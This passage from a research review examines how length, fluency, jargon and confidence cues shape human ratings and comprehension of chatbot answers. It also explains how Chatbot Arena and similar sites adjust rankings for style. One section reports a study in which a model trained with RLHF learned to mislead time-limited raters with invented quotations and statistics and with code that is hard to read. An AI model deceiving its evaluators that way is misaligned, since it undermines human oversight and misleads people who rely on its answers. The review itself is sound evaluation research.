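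*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that a visible cue can affect accuracy ratings about as much as correctness does. Participants read correct and incorrect chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, with labels that showed high or low confidence. Correct answers got an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. Answers with a high-confidence label also averaged 3.77, and those with a low-confidence label 3.62. Length may be a weaker cue than a confidence label, but the small difference in ratings between correct and incorrect answers shows how little people could tell from the content.

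### Raters with a few minutes per answer

The argument about the effort of checking suggests that training on hurried judgements could teach a model to look right without being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's output from before and after RLHF. The model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers in one task, and wrote short programs in the other.

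The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or about 3,700 words. An ordinary reader would need about 15 minutes to read that much, but the raters had three. For the programs, they had ten minutes and could run tests. After RLHF, raters approved of more of the model's output, although it was correct hardly more often than before. They also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers.

The raters seem to have been limited by how much they could check in the time they had, not by a lack of effort. Those on the reading task used their full three minutes on answers from both before and after RLHF, and earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for an incorrect one. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the output of the model after RLHF.

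Raters missed errors for different reasons in the two tasks. On the reading task, the trained model backed its wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, and its arguments were more consistent than before training. This fits the idea that polish hides errors. But its wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer separate parts and more tangled logic. Raters could no longer find the fault by reading, so they relied on a few simple tests, which the programs often passed. Text that is hard to follow can therefore hide an error too, if the rater has another reason to approve it.

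In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise serious doubts about how the model came to write this way. They examined the code and found that on the reading task the reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether it was true. The language model was given only the start of each passage, which was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. It therefore had no way to learn to answer correctly and could only learn to be persuasive.

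When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%. They tried this in only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human raters. They say the general risk is plausible and dispute only that this experiment shows how large it is under normal training.

The critique matters less for what raters believe. People read the model's arguments under a time limit and accepted more of the false ones, however the model learned to write them. But nobody varied length by itself, so the invented evidence may have mattered more than length.

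### When more text exposes the error

Although a longer answer takes more effort to check, an explanation may contain the step that went wrong, whereas a bare answer gives a rater nothing to examine. One of the physics questions that Steyvers and colleagues used was what two carts have in common right after they collide and stick together. The answer is their velocity. Someone who has forgotten their physics can't judge the word "velocity" alone, but can see that two carts stuck together must move at the same speed once the explanation mentions it. They could spot the error in a wrong explanation just as easily.

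Contradictions help even readers who know nothing about the subject notice errors. Suppose the padded answer about bread said that cold slows staling and then, a sentence later, that bread goes stale faster in the fridge. A reader could see that something was wrong without knowing any chemistry, but would be much less likely to notice if the first sentence said that refrigeration "attenuates the kinetics of retrogradation". A longer answer gives readers more chances to spot a contradiction, but jargon can take away that advantage.

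For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT, then tested their observations in an experiment. Explanations made people rely on the model more, even when it was wrong, but inconsistencies within an explanation reduced this misplaced reliance. An explanation could therefore alert people to an error if it was visibly flawed, but mislead them if it was wrong and coherent. The model that Wen and colleagues studied produced fewer such inconsistencies after RLHF. Before RLHF, its responses sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which raters easily caught.

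People who notice a contradiction may still not reach the right answer. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants answered questions with help from a model called Theta. They were right 67% of the time when Theta was right and 25% of the time when it was wrong. The consistency of Theta's explanations affected every secondary measure of reliance but had no reliable effect on participants' accuracy. This is less of a problem for raters, who can mark down a contradictory answer without knowing the correct one.

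*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) predicted that people would judge answers best at medium length, because explanations help until they become too long to check. It found some evidence for this. Participants had to agree with a model's correct answers and reject its wrong ones. They did better with medium-length answers than with short ones, while long answers brought no comparable gain. Because the result combines correct and wrong answers, it does not by itself show that people caught more errors at medium length. They may instead have become better at recognising correct answers.

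The kind of extra text probably matters as much as the amount. Kim and colleagues also tested clickable sources, which lengthen an answer but make it easier to check. When answers included sources, people relied more on the correct ones and less on the wrong ones.

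## Studies of readers with a practical need: patients, researchers and translation users

Most raters in the experiments so far judged answers to questions they had not asked. A patient with a scan report, a scientist choosing what to read or someone with a translated letter has to use the text afterwards. A preference vote does not separate whether such readers like a text, trust it, understand it and can still use its information after the text is taken away. Researchers can ask them about the first two and test the other two.

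Few experiments recruit people with a real need for the text. In most of the experiments below, researchers chose the texts, paid people to read them, and gave these readers a reason to read carefully by setting a test or showing them the original.

### Doctors' replies and a chatbot's

An early study of medical answers shows how easily length can confound the results. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions Posted to a Public Social Media Forum* (2023), John Ayers and colleagues gave ChatGPT 195 questions that a doctor had answered on Reddit. Health professionals who did not know who had written which reply preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of their evaluations. They rated 78.5% of its replies good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the doctors'.

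The doctors' replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. A doctor answering strangers for free may write only two or three sentences, while a reply four times as long has room for warning signs, next steps and some sympathy. Doctors' longer replies scored better than their short ones but still below the chatbot's, which suggests length was not the whole explanation. However, nobody shortened the chatbot's replies or lengthened the doctors', so the study cannot show how much of the preference was due to length.

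The evaluators also co-wrote the paper, and they were not the patients who had asked the questions. They judged accuracy only as part of overall quality, and nobody tested whether a patient would have understood either reply. The result is best read as what professionals thought of a 2022 chatbot's long, polite answers compared with brief ones.

### What readers learn from simplified text

The largest test of comprehension comes from Google's *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a Gemini model simplify 31 passages from medicine, law, finance and other fields while keeping as much of the content as possible. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to see the original, the simplified version or both, and asked two multiple-choice questions about each passage. They screened out anyone who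 had studied the subject.

Readers of the originals got 44.3% of the questions right, compared with 48.2% for readers of the simplified versions. Each question had five options, so blind guessing would get 20% right. If people either knew an answer or guessed blindly, the share they knew rose from about 30% to about 35%. The gain was much larger for passages from biomedical papers, at 14.6 percentage points.

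Some participants had to answer questions after the passage disappeared, which is closer to a patient's situation after leaving a clinic. Their scores were up to about 9 points lower with either version, but the simplified text kept its advantage of about 4 points. The experiment did not study people's later decisions, such as those about treatment or a lease.

People also felt more confident in their answers after reading the simplified text, by 0.24 on a scale from −2 to 2, and found the questions easier, by 0.33. On average, perceived ease and comprehension both rose, but confidence rose clearly in more of the subject areas than comprehension did. Some readers may have felt more confident without understanding more, although a rating scale may also pick up small changes more easily than scoring answers as right or wrong.

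People who struggle most with the original text may gain more from a simpler version. *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation* (İlgen and Hattab, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which simplifying health texts raised accuracy from 33% to 59%, with the largest gains among people with less education or limited English.

### When ratings and understanding come apart

These results compare hard text with easier text, and findings differ when both versions are meant for lay readers. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had a model write six plain summaries for each of 50 scientific abstracts that already had one written by people. They asked 150 crowdworkers without medical training to rate the summaries and answer multiple-choice questions about them.

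The crowdworkers rated the model's summaries about as highly as the human ones for simplicity, coherence and faithfulness. But they answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human summaries, which were also the shortest. A separate test, in which people wrote down what they remembered, showed no clear difference. A preference vote on these summaries would probably have been close to even, and would not have shown the difference in understanding.

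Readability formulas pointed in the wrong direction, rating the model's summaries as easier than the human ones. The widely used Flesch–Kincaid formula shows how this can happen. It estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The sentence "The drug was no better than placebo" has 7 words and 10 syllables, which gives a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 4.0. Adding the definition "a dummy pill with no drug in it" makes it 15 words and 19 syllables and raises the grade to 5.2, although the definition may be the only thing that lets a layperson understand the sentence. Guo and colleagues found that comprehension was better for summaries that readers thought gave enough background. Perplexity did not reliably predict comprehension.

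Higher ratings went with slightly better comprehension. Among the 459 judgements that passed strict checks on attention and timing, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a comprehension score about 0.04 to 0.05 higher on a normalised scale. This held for all five qualities rated, from simplicity to faithfulness. The weakness of the link explains how readers could give two kinds of summary similar ratings and still learn more from one of them.

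Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ReLay*, found no link between how highly people rated summaries and how well they understood them. Fifty people without medical training each read three summaries written by experts for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary to suit them. Comprehension scores averaged 9.83 for the personalised summaries and 9.03 for the expert ones, and the personalised summaries were rated about 0.29 higher on a five-point scale. But no correlation between ratings and comprehension was stronger than 0.08.

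With 50 people and an observed correlation of 0.08, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as about 0.35, so the study could have missed a moderate link. The two studies also made different comparisons. Chan and colleagues seem to have correlated scores across people, and some people give high marks to everything. Guo and colleagues adjusted for each person's general level, which comes closer to testing whether a person understands more of the texts they rate higher. A rater choosing between two answers also compares one text with another, so the weak positive link is probably the better guide.

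The advantage of personalised summaries is also hard to interpret, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The two kinds of summary differed in length and style as well as in who wrote them, and everyone read the expert summaries first. People had also discussed the topic with the chatbot before reading its summary, and may have learned from that. The comparison is also not especially demanding. Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, note that earlier studies found Cochrane's plain summaries generally difficult to read.

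Much of the research on patients still relies on ratings. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a meta-analysis of 38 studies with 387 lay evaluators and 121 clinicians, used ratings and readability formulas as its main outcomes. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* reviews 28 studies and reports that simplified summaries were associated with higher ratings for clarity and more confidence among patients. Both outcomes matter to patients, but neither shows that they understood what the scan found.

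### Translations that read well and leave things out

A translation can be easy to read because it omits the difficult parts. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would notice. They showed 306 people English texts prepared in advance and presented them as the output of TransLingo, a system that had supposedly translated them into Chinese and back. The easier version was a paraphrase that ChatGPT-4 wrote to be readable. For the version closer to the source, a researcher revised the paraphrase to restore content that it had simplified or dropped.

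Each person read two texts, either simple stories with sentences of about 15 words or passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* with sentences of about 72. They saw the source next to the translation and rated "the overall quality of the translation compared to the original source text" from 1 to 7.

The table gives the average rating, the gain in a standard reading-ease score, and the overlap in content words. The overlap is the number of content words found in both the source and the output, divided by the number found in either.

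| Source and version | Gain in reading ease | Word overlap | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple story, easier version | 14 | 0.38 | 5.27 |
| Simple story, closer version | 5 | 0.71 | 5.85 |
| *Meditations*, easier version | 70 | 0.14 | 5.21 |
| *Meditations*, closer version | 56 | 0.45 | 5.23 |

For the stories, people rated the closer version 0.58 points higher than the easier one. For the *Meditations*, the two versions scored almost the same, although the easier one shared far fewer words with the source. Trust in the system, on a scale from 0 to 10, averaged 7.43 after the closer versions of the stories and 6.70 after the easier ones, with no reliable difference for the *Meditations*.

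The easier version did not win with either kind of source, contrary to the simplest theory of fluency, in which readers give the highest ratings to whatever is easiest to read. The ratings seem to have depended on whether people could check the output. A missing detail is easy to notice in a children's story but much harder to find in a 72-word sentence about paternal affection, and some people may not have looked for it. Others may have noticed the omissions but thought the gain in readability was worth it. A single overall score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

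Mao and colleagues also tested the two versions in different periods between August 2023 and February 2025, when people's experience of AI was changing fast. If people in one period were stricter with every text, the comparison between versions would shift equally for both sources. This could not by itself explain why the stories and the *Meditations* gave different results, but it could hide a preference for the closer version of the *Meditations* or exaggerate the one for the stories. The difference between the two sources was also only moderately clear (p = .034) and was based on two texts of each kind, which differed in period and genre as well as difficulty.

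Nearly everyone in this experiment was a native speaker of English comparing English with English. If they could not reward faithfulness in a hard text, people who depend on translations are unlikely to do better, because they usually cannot read one of the two languages. Mao and colleagues warn that training a model on overall preferences could therefore favour readable translations that lose content.

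### Researchers reading abstracts

Specialists should be better at judging whether a text has left something out. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with a machine learning background, most of them with a doctorate, to assess abstracts of papers in the field. Each paper had its authors' original abstract, a version edited by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, and one the same model wrote from the full paper. The prompts asked the model for 150 to 200 words in short, direct sentences.

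Participants read one version of the abstract for each of three papers and rated their agreement with 18 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Akpinar and colleagues combined the scores into five qualities. Among these, clarity covered clear language, logical structure and the absence of inessential information. Comprehensiveness covered whether the abstract conveyed the aims, results and conclusions. Trust covered whether the abstract seemed plausible and whether the reader trusted the research behind it. Half the participants knew how each abstract had been written, and the others had to guess.

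| Version | Clarity: not told / told | Comprehensiveness: not told / told | Trust: not told / told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the authors | 0.63 / 0.98 | 0.49 / 0.68 | 0.38 / 0.78 |
| Edited by the model | 0.82 / 1.38 | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.28 / 0.83 |
| Written by the model | 0.81 / 1.04 | 0.46 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.54 |

Both model versions scored slightly higher for clarity than the authors' own, but the differences were not significant. When participants then saw all three versions side by side, those who did not know the source showed no clear preference, while 55% of those who did know chose the edited version. The idea of a human text edited by a model apparently influenced these readers at least as much as the wording did, since the wording alone had not produced a preference.

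Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure raised trust even in abstracts written entirely by the model. Their estimates hardly support this, because trust in those abstracts rose only from 0.51 to 0.54. The rise was larger for the other two versions, but the published tests compare each average with a neutral score of zero and do not test the difference between the groups with and without disclosure. Participants guessed the source correctly in only 35 of 98 cases, about as many as expected by chance.

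Their comments are more informative about jargon than the scores are. They complained 22 times that technical vocabulary in the model's abstracts hid a lack of concrete results. They disagreed about the technical detail in the authors' abstracts, which some found excessive and others well balanced. So even within one field, specialists do not agree on how technical a summary should be, but they do seem to object to technical terms that carry no information.

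### Poems that are easier to understand

Poetry is an extreme case of text that some readers value for its difficulty. In *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable From Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably*, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) compared poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to the present day, with imitations by ChatGPT. Non-expert readers did slightly worse than chance at picking out the human poems, and a separate group of 696 people rated the imitations higher for overall quality.

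Porter and Machery suggest that ChatGPT's imitations were easier to understand than the human poems. A poem by T. S. Eliot may need several readings, while ChatGPT's imitation states its theme and mood outright. Readers complained more often that the human poems made no sense, which gives this explanation some support. But Porter and Machery did not test comprehension or vary a poem's difficulty, and the two sets differed in other ways. For example, ChatGPT's poems at that time tended to rhyme in regular stanzas and, unlike Chaucer's, used modern English.

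Being easy to understand could also raise a poem's rating in two ways. Readers might enjoy a poem because it takes little effort, as processing-fluency research suggests. Or they might have missed the harder poem's meaning altogether and rated only the part they understood. Giving some readers a short prose explanation before a difficult poem would help test whether difficulty lowers ratings. If the poem's ratings then rose towards those of the imitation, difficulty was probably part of the reason they had been lower, because the poem itself had not changed. Familiarity with poetry should have a similar effect, so the finding may not hold for people who read Eliot for pleasure.

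The result is a weak guide to practical text. People read poems for enjoyment, but a patient may enjoy an easy report and still misunderstand it.

### When a technical term saves effort

Crowdworkers preferred GPT-4o's plain version to its jargon-laden one by a wide margin, and lawyers also preferred plain contracts. But the lawyers lost no information when the legalese was removed, and scientific terms often carry information that is hard to put in other words.

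In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), scientists and engineers read summaries from outside their own discipline and favoured a language model's simplified versions for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements. This suggests that another field's vocabulary is hard even for readers with a scientific education. Plain paraphrases of terms such as "NP-hard" made the summaries easier to read but less precise.

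To a computer scientist, "NP-hard" means that a problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so they don't expect a fast method that always finds the exact answer. "Very difficult for computers" is easier for everyone else, but a specialist can't tell from it whether the problem is slow to solve, needs too much memory or has no solution at all, and may have to open the paper to find out. The term saves the specialist this effort because no phrase of similar length could replace it.

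The plainest version can lose its advantage even among readers who are not specialists. In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments, each with about 200 crowdworkers, who read summaries of research papers at three levels of complexity. People who knew little about the topic generally had the best reading experience with the plainest summaries, while those who knew more reported much the same experience with all three.

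The better-informed readers were also more likely to skip sections of the plainest summaries, most often the section on a study's limitations. The plain summaries contained less information in two of the experiments, but these readers still skipped sections in the third, where the researchers had tried to keep the details and explain them. They may have assumed they would learn little from a very plain summary. That would be sensible with most texts, but a patient who skips the limitations could trust a weak study too much.

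Ratings of reading experience would not have shown this, because the better-informed readers found the plain summaries as engaging as the complex ones. To learn whether an answer suits experts, developers need to have experts rate it and also find out what those experts read and what they skipped.

### Condescension and lost accuracy

İlgen and Hattab argue that simplifying health information can also make it unintentionally condescending, bossy or emotionally flat. They add that text which seems generic or dismissive of complexity may reduce trust, particularly among groups with historical reasons to distrust medicine. They propose a scoring method with separate ratings for clarity, trustworthiness and tone, but do not test how often these problems occur.

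August and colleagues cite a study by Silvagnoli and colleagues in which most people preferred summaries of medium complexity, finding the plainest version too simple and the most complex one too hard. This fits the earlier suggestion that raters prefer ordinary adult prose to both jargon and language meant for a child. It does not show that readers felt talked down to, since they may just have wanted more detail.

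Lost accuracy is the more serious objection, because readers may not notice it. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* lists ways a simplified report can mislead, such as dropping a relevant nuance or failing to convey that a diagnosis is uncertain. For example, a radiologist might write that a scan "cannot exclude" a small fracture. Simplifying this to "You have no fracture" makes it much plainer but could make it false, and a patient who sees only the simplified version would have good reason to rate it highly for clarity.

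In *FactPICO* (2024), experts checked model-written summaries of medical studies. The simpler summaries by GPT-4 and Llama 2 contained more invented information than those by Alpaca, an older and weaker model. Those systems are now out of date, but Chan and colleagues found a related problem with newer ones. When they gave GPT-5.2 a profile of the reader, the share of its explanatory claims that a machine judge could verify from medical literature fell from 64% to 51%. The judge saw only five short excerpts for each check, so an unverified claim was not necessarily false. Still, the added explanations that help a lay reader follow the text also give a model more chances to be wrong.

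Participants in that study rated their personalised summaries 0.23 points higher than the expert ones for faithfulness to the research. Chan and colleagues treated this score as a measure of perceived faithfulness and checked the facts separately. Lay readers can judge whether an explanation is clear, but they usually need someone else to check whether it is true.

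## Observation: what votes and preference records show

On public voting sites, the longer of two answers tends to win, but panels of raters in the controlled rewrites mostly chose the shorter version. The way the sites turn votes into scores and estimate the effect of length explains much of this apparent contradiction.

### From votes to scores

The research group LMSYS launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. The site later became a company called LMArena, now called Arena. Visitors learn which models wrote the answers only after they vote, and can then continue the conversation with two newly chosen models. Both new models receive the winning answer as context, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, released with 140,000 conversations in July 2025. About a quarter of the recent questions involved code, and slightly more than half were in English.

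Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to fit reward models. Arena gives each model a single score for all its answers, β_A for model A and β_B for model B. A logistic regression finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Each vote is one row of data, with +1 in the column for the left-hand model, −1 in the column for the right-hand model, and 0 in every other column.

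Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so A's score must be ln 1.5, or about 0.41, above B's. If B beats model C by the same margin, the formula predicts that A would beat C with odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, which is a 69% chance of winning. This prediction is possible even if no visitor ever compared A with C.

Arena presents the scores on an Elo-like scale. A 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which applies Arena's method to a separate set of votes.

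This basic formula includes only which two models took part. If visitors like long answers, a model that writes them will get a higher score, and nobody can tell from the score whether it came from length or accuracy.

### How style control adds length

In August 2024, LMSYS introduced style control, which adds terms for presentation to the regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes four of them: the length of an answer in tokens, and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, the method divides the difference between the two answers by their total:

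z = normalize((length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B))

This term enters the formula beside the models' scores, multiplied by a coefficient γ:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

The regression estimates γ and the models' scores from the same votes. If longer answers win more often than the scores would predict, γ is positive. The scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers were equally long.

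Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes the measure proportional. LMSYS gives the example of two pairs of answers that both differ by 20 tokens. The ratio is 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. This is sensible for short answers, where 20 tokens can be a whole extra sentence, but less so for long ones, because answers of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens also give 0.33, although the longer one has about 750 more words to read.

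Length was the dominant style factor. Its coefficient was almost the same when Chen, Chiang and colleagues fitted a larger statistical model that also included emoji and tone, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025).

| Feature | 2024 | 2024, leaving out length | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.2381 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.0201 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.0290 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.0135 |

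The coefficient of 0.2381 is hard to interpret because its unit depends on a step in the formula called "normalize", which LMSYS does not define. The step most likely divides the length ratio by its standard deviation, since LMSYS says that coefficients need proper normalising before they can be compared. One unit would then be a typical difference in length between two answers. If the ratio instead went into the regression unchanged, one unit would be the difference between an answer and an empty one, since the ratio can only range from −1 to 1. Writing twice as much as a rival would then raise an answer's chance of winning only to 52%.

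On that reading, one extra unit of length multiplies an answer's odds of winning by e^0.2381, or about 1.27. If the two models have equal scores, that raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. Suppose the standard deviation of the ratio is 0.3, which is the ratio for answers of 260 and 140 tokens. The 40-token answer in the example would then have a 57% chance of beating the 20-token one, and the 520-token answer would have a 50.4% chance against the 500-token one.

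A 56% chance of winning equals a lead of about 41 points on Arena's scale. In an example ranking that LMArena's *Arena-Rank* computes from the released votes without style control, only 63 points separate the first model from the tenth. A model whose answers always ran one unit longer than its rivals' could therefore gain several places from length alone.

### How the rankings moved

LMSYS published how each kind of control affected the 2024 ranking. The table shows six of the models. Several share a rank because their scores were too close to separate.

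| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2 mini and GPT-4o mini, both small versions of larger models, had ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell well below it. Claude 3 Opus rose six places overall and seven on questions Arena classed as hard. Llama 3.1 405B kept its overall rank and moved only from fourth to third on hard questions, although LMSYS says it rose substantially.

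Controlling for formatting changed Claude 3 Opus's rank more than controlling for length did, even though length has by far the larger coefficient. A coefficient gives the effect of one unit of a feature, but a model's change in rank also depends on how much it uses that feature compared with other models. The formatting coefficients also grow when length is left out of the regression, so controlling for formatting alone also adjusts for some of the effect of length.

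Chen and colleagues had a Gemini model label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. These win rates aren't adjusted for answer length or for which models wrote the answers, and in the regression, the coefficients for tone were much smaller than the one for length. Warm wording often comes with extra words. The padded answer about bread, for example, opens by calling the question interesting, which makes it both friendlier and longer. A regression divides any advantage from such wording between tone and length.

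### Arena's current method

According to *RSI Arena*, style control has been the default for the text leaderboard since May 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several later changes to the data. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Since May 2026, it has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site turns into comparisons partway through. These chats tend to involve longer and harder questions and more often concern code.

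Arena found two more biases in the new votes and added a term to the regression for each. Visitors favoured the answer on the left, even though an answer's position has nothing to do with its content. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier answers, but they may have had a good reason for this, such as a more consistent conversation.

In August 2025, Arena went back to the plain formula for answers that draw on web searches, because style affected those votes differently. *Search Arena* (2025), which analyses more than 12,000 votes on such answers, treats the preferred answer as the one that suited the visitor, not as the objectively correct one, and the same caution applies to ordinary votes.

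The preference for length seems to have persisted. When LMArena released the votes in July 2025, it described its style coefficients as fairly stable over time. In October 2026, *RSI Arena* again reported that people prefer longer and more formatted answers, and it still used the coefficients Arena published in 2024 as a standard of comparison.

### Showdown: a different site and different users

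People who visit a website to compare chatbots may not be typical users. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on votes from registered users of a chat application. The application occasionally shows a user two answers to their latest message, one from the model they are already using and one from another model. The user can choose either answer, "both good" or "both bad".

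Few of the users were enthusiasts, since about 60% took part in three comparisons or fewer. Their median age was 31, and 89% had a college degree. Scale AI worked out their education from their CVs, which suggests that many of them also do paid work for the company. Coding made up 12% of their questions, about half its share on Arena, and most questions could be answered with a high school or undergraduate education.

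On Showdown, the left-hand answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. If the side an answer appeared on made no difference, the shorter answer won 20% of these comparisons and 13% were ties, so the longer answer won 77% of those with a winner.

That looks like a much stronger preference than Arena's. For answers of 3,000 and 1,000 tokens, Arena's coefficient would give the longer one about a 60% chance of winning, again assuming a standard deviation of 0.3. But the Showdown percentages don't account for which models wrote the answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote some of the longest answers and ranked first before any adjustment, so each of its wins made length look more popular, even when users chose it for other reasons.

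When Scale AI adjusted its Showdown rankings for answer length alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Adjusting for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, because o3 often returned plain text where other models used headings and lists. Longer and more heavily formatted answers therefore win more often on both Showdown and Arena, even though the two have different users and questions. They do not provide comparable estimates of how much more often.

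### Why padding and useful detail look the same

The length coefficient can't be explained just by some models consistently writing longer and better answers than others, because the models' scores could account for those wins. The coefficient therefore depends mainly on how the difference in length between the same two models varies from question to question. But a model's longer-than-usual answers may also contain more useful content, so the coefficient may not measure the effect of length alone.

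LMSYS gives the example of a question that requires reasoning. A model that works through the steps will write a longer answer that is also more likely to be correct. When a visitor votes for that answer because it is correct, the vote also adds to the evidence that people prefer longer answers, even if the visitor would have preferred the same reasoning in half the words.

When LMSYS left length out of the regression on the same votes, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists then included part of the effect of length. In the same way, anything useful that long answers contain and the regression leaves out adds to the coefficient for length.

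In the following invented example, voters dislike padding, but the longer answer still wins 56% of the time.

| What the longer answer adds | Share of pairs | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Useful detail | 50% | 70% |
| Only padding | 50% | 42% |
| All pairs | 100% | 56% |

The 42% is consistent with the controlled rewrites, in which the longer version received 39% to 50% of individual votes. Voters who chose the longer answer 56% of the time, regardless of what the extra text added, would produce the same total. A regression that includes only length cannot distinguish these two groups of voters.

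This could explain why longer answers can do better in large vote records while shorter ones do better in controlled rewrites, which keep most of an answer's content. Some voters may still really like padding. LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned randomised trials of length, which would test the explanation on the site's own visitors.

The same problem affects the adjusted rankings. If part of the length coefficient comes from useful detail, style control penalises models for providing it. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applies style control to votes from the French site Compar:IA, warns that a model's adjusted score "should not be read as pure skill".

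Another result from Showdown shows why a regression coefficient may not reflect what users like. Users preferred answers that took longer to load, even when the regression controlled for length and formatting, although few people enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that users associate a longer wait with deeper thinking, but adds that a variable missing from the regression could be responsible. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, draws almost the opposite conclusion from Arena votes. Models that reason before answering did worse in those votes than their scores on standard tests would predict, and Caoui attributes this to a dislike of slow responses. Researchers should be equally careful about concluding that people like extra words.

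### Evenly matched models

In a blog post, Andy Liu (2026) used the released Arena votes to test whether length still affects votes when two models are about equally good. He first predicted the winners of 98,000 votes from 11 features of the text, without using the models' identities. Given one random win and one random loss, this method ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the strongest predictor by far.

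When Liu then looked only at pairs of models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14. If he standardised the features, as is usual in this kind of regression, one standard deviation of extra length would give an answer a 64% chance of winning with the first coefficient and 53% with the second. Much of the apparent advantage of length therefore seems to come from strong models writing more than weak ones.

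Part of the fall may also be due to the number of paragraphs, another of the 11 features, which became more important in the close pairs. Longer answers usually have more paragraphs, so the paragraph count may have captured some of the effect of length.

Liu's figures suggest that presentation has some influence on close contests between models, or that it correlates with something in the content that does. His conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched is too strong. In the close pairs, the text features ranked wins above losses only 58.5% of the time. That was better than the 53% achieved using the models' overall win rates, but Liu had selected these pairs because their win rates were nearly equal.

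### Reading level

Liu's features included the Flesch–Kincaid grade, so his analysis is relevant to complexity as well as length. He does not report a coefficient for it, but the three strongest features were word count, bold text and paragraph structure. Reading grade may have mattered less than these, or it may have helped with some questions and hurt with others, so that the effects cancelled out.

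Caoui's analysis, which lets visitors' preferences vary with the question, supports the second possibility. Complex language made answers to mathematics and coding questions more attractive, but it made answers to most requests for practical guidance less attractive. This fits the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which general readers rejected jargon in answers to short everyday questions. It also suggests that the padded answer about bread would do badly on Arena because of its vocabulary, even if its length helped.

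However, people who vote for a complex answer about code may not prefer jargon, because the answer may need its technical terms. Reading level also varies by company. Caoui finds that OpenAI's models have become easier to read over time while Anthropic's have become more complex, so a preference for one company's models can look like a preference for simpler or more complex language. Caoui calls the paper a preliminary draft, and its estimates come from the same kind of observational votes as Arena's. The estimates are better evidence that the effect of complexity depends on the task than they are of the size of that effect.

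### How far voters differ from the average

An average preference for longer answers can hide opposite preferences among voters. If half of all voters chose the longer answer 72% of the time and the other half chose it 40% of the time, the average would again be 56%, which would describe neither group well.

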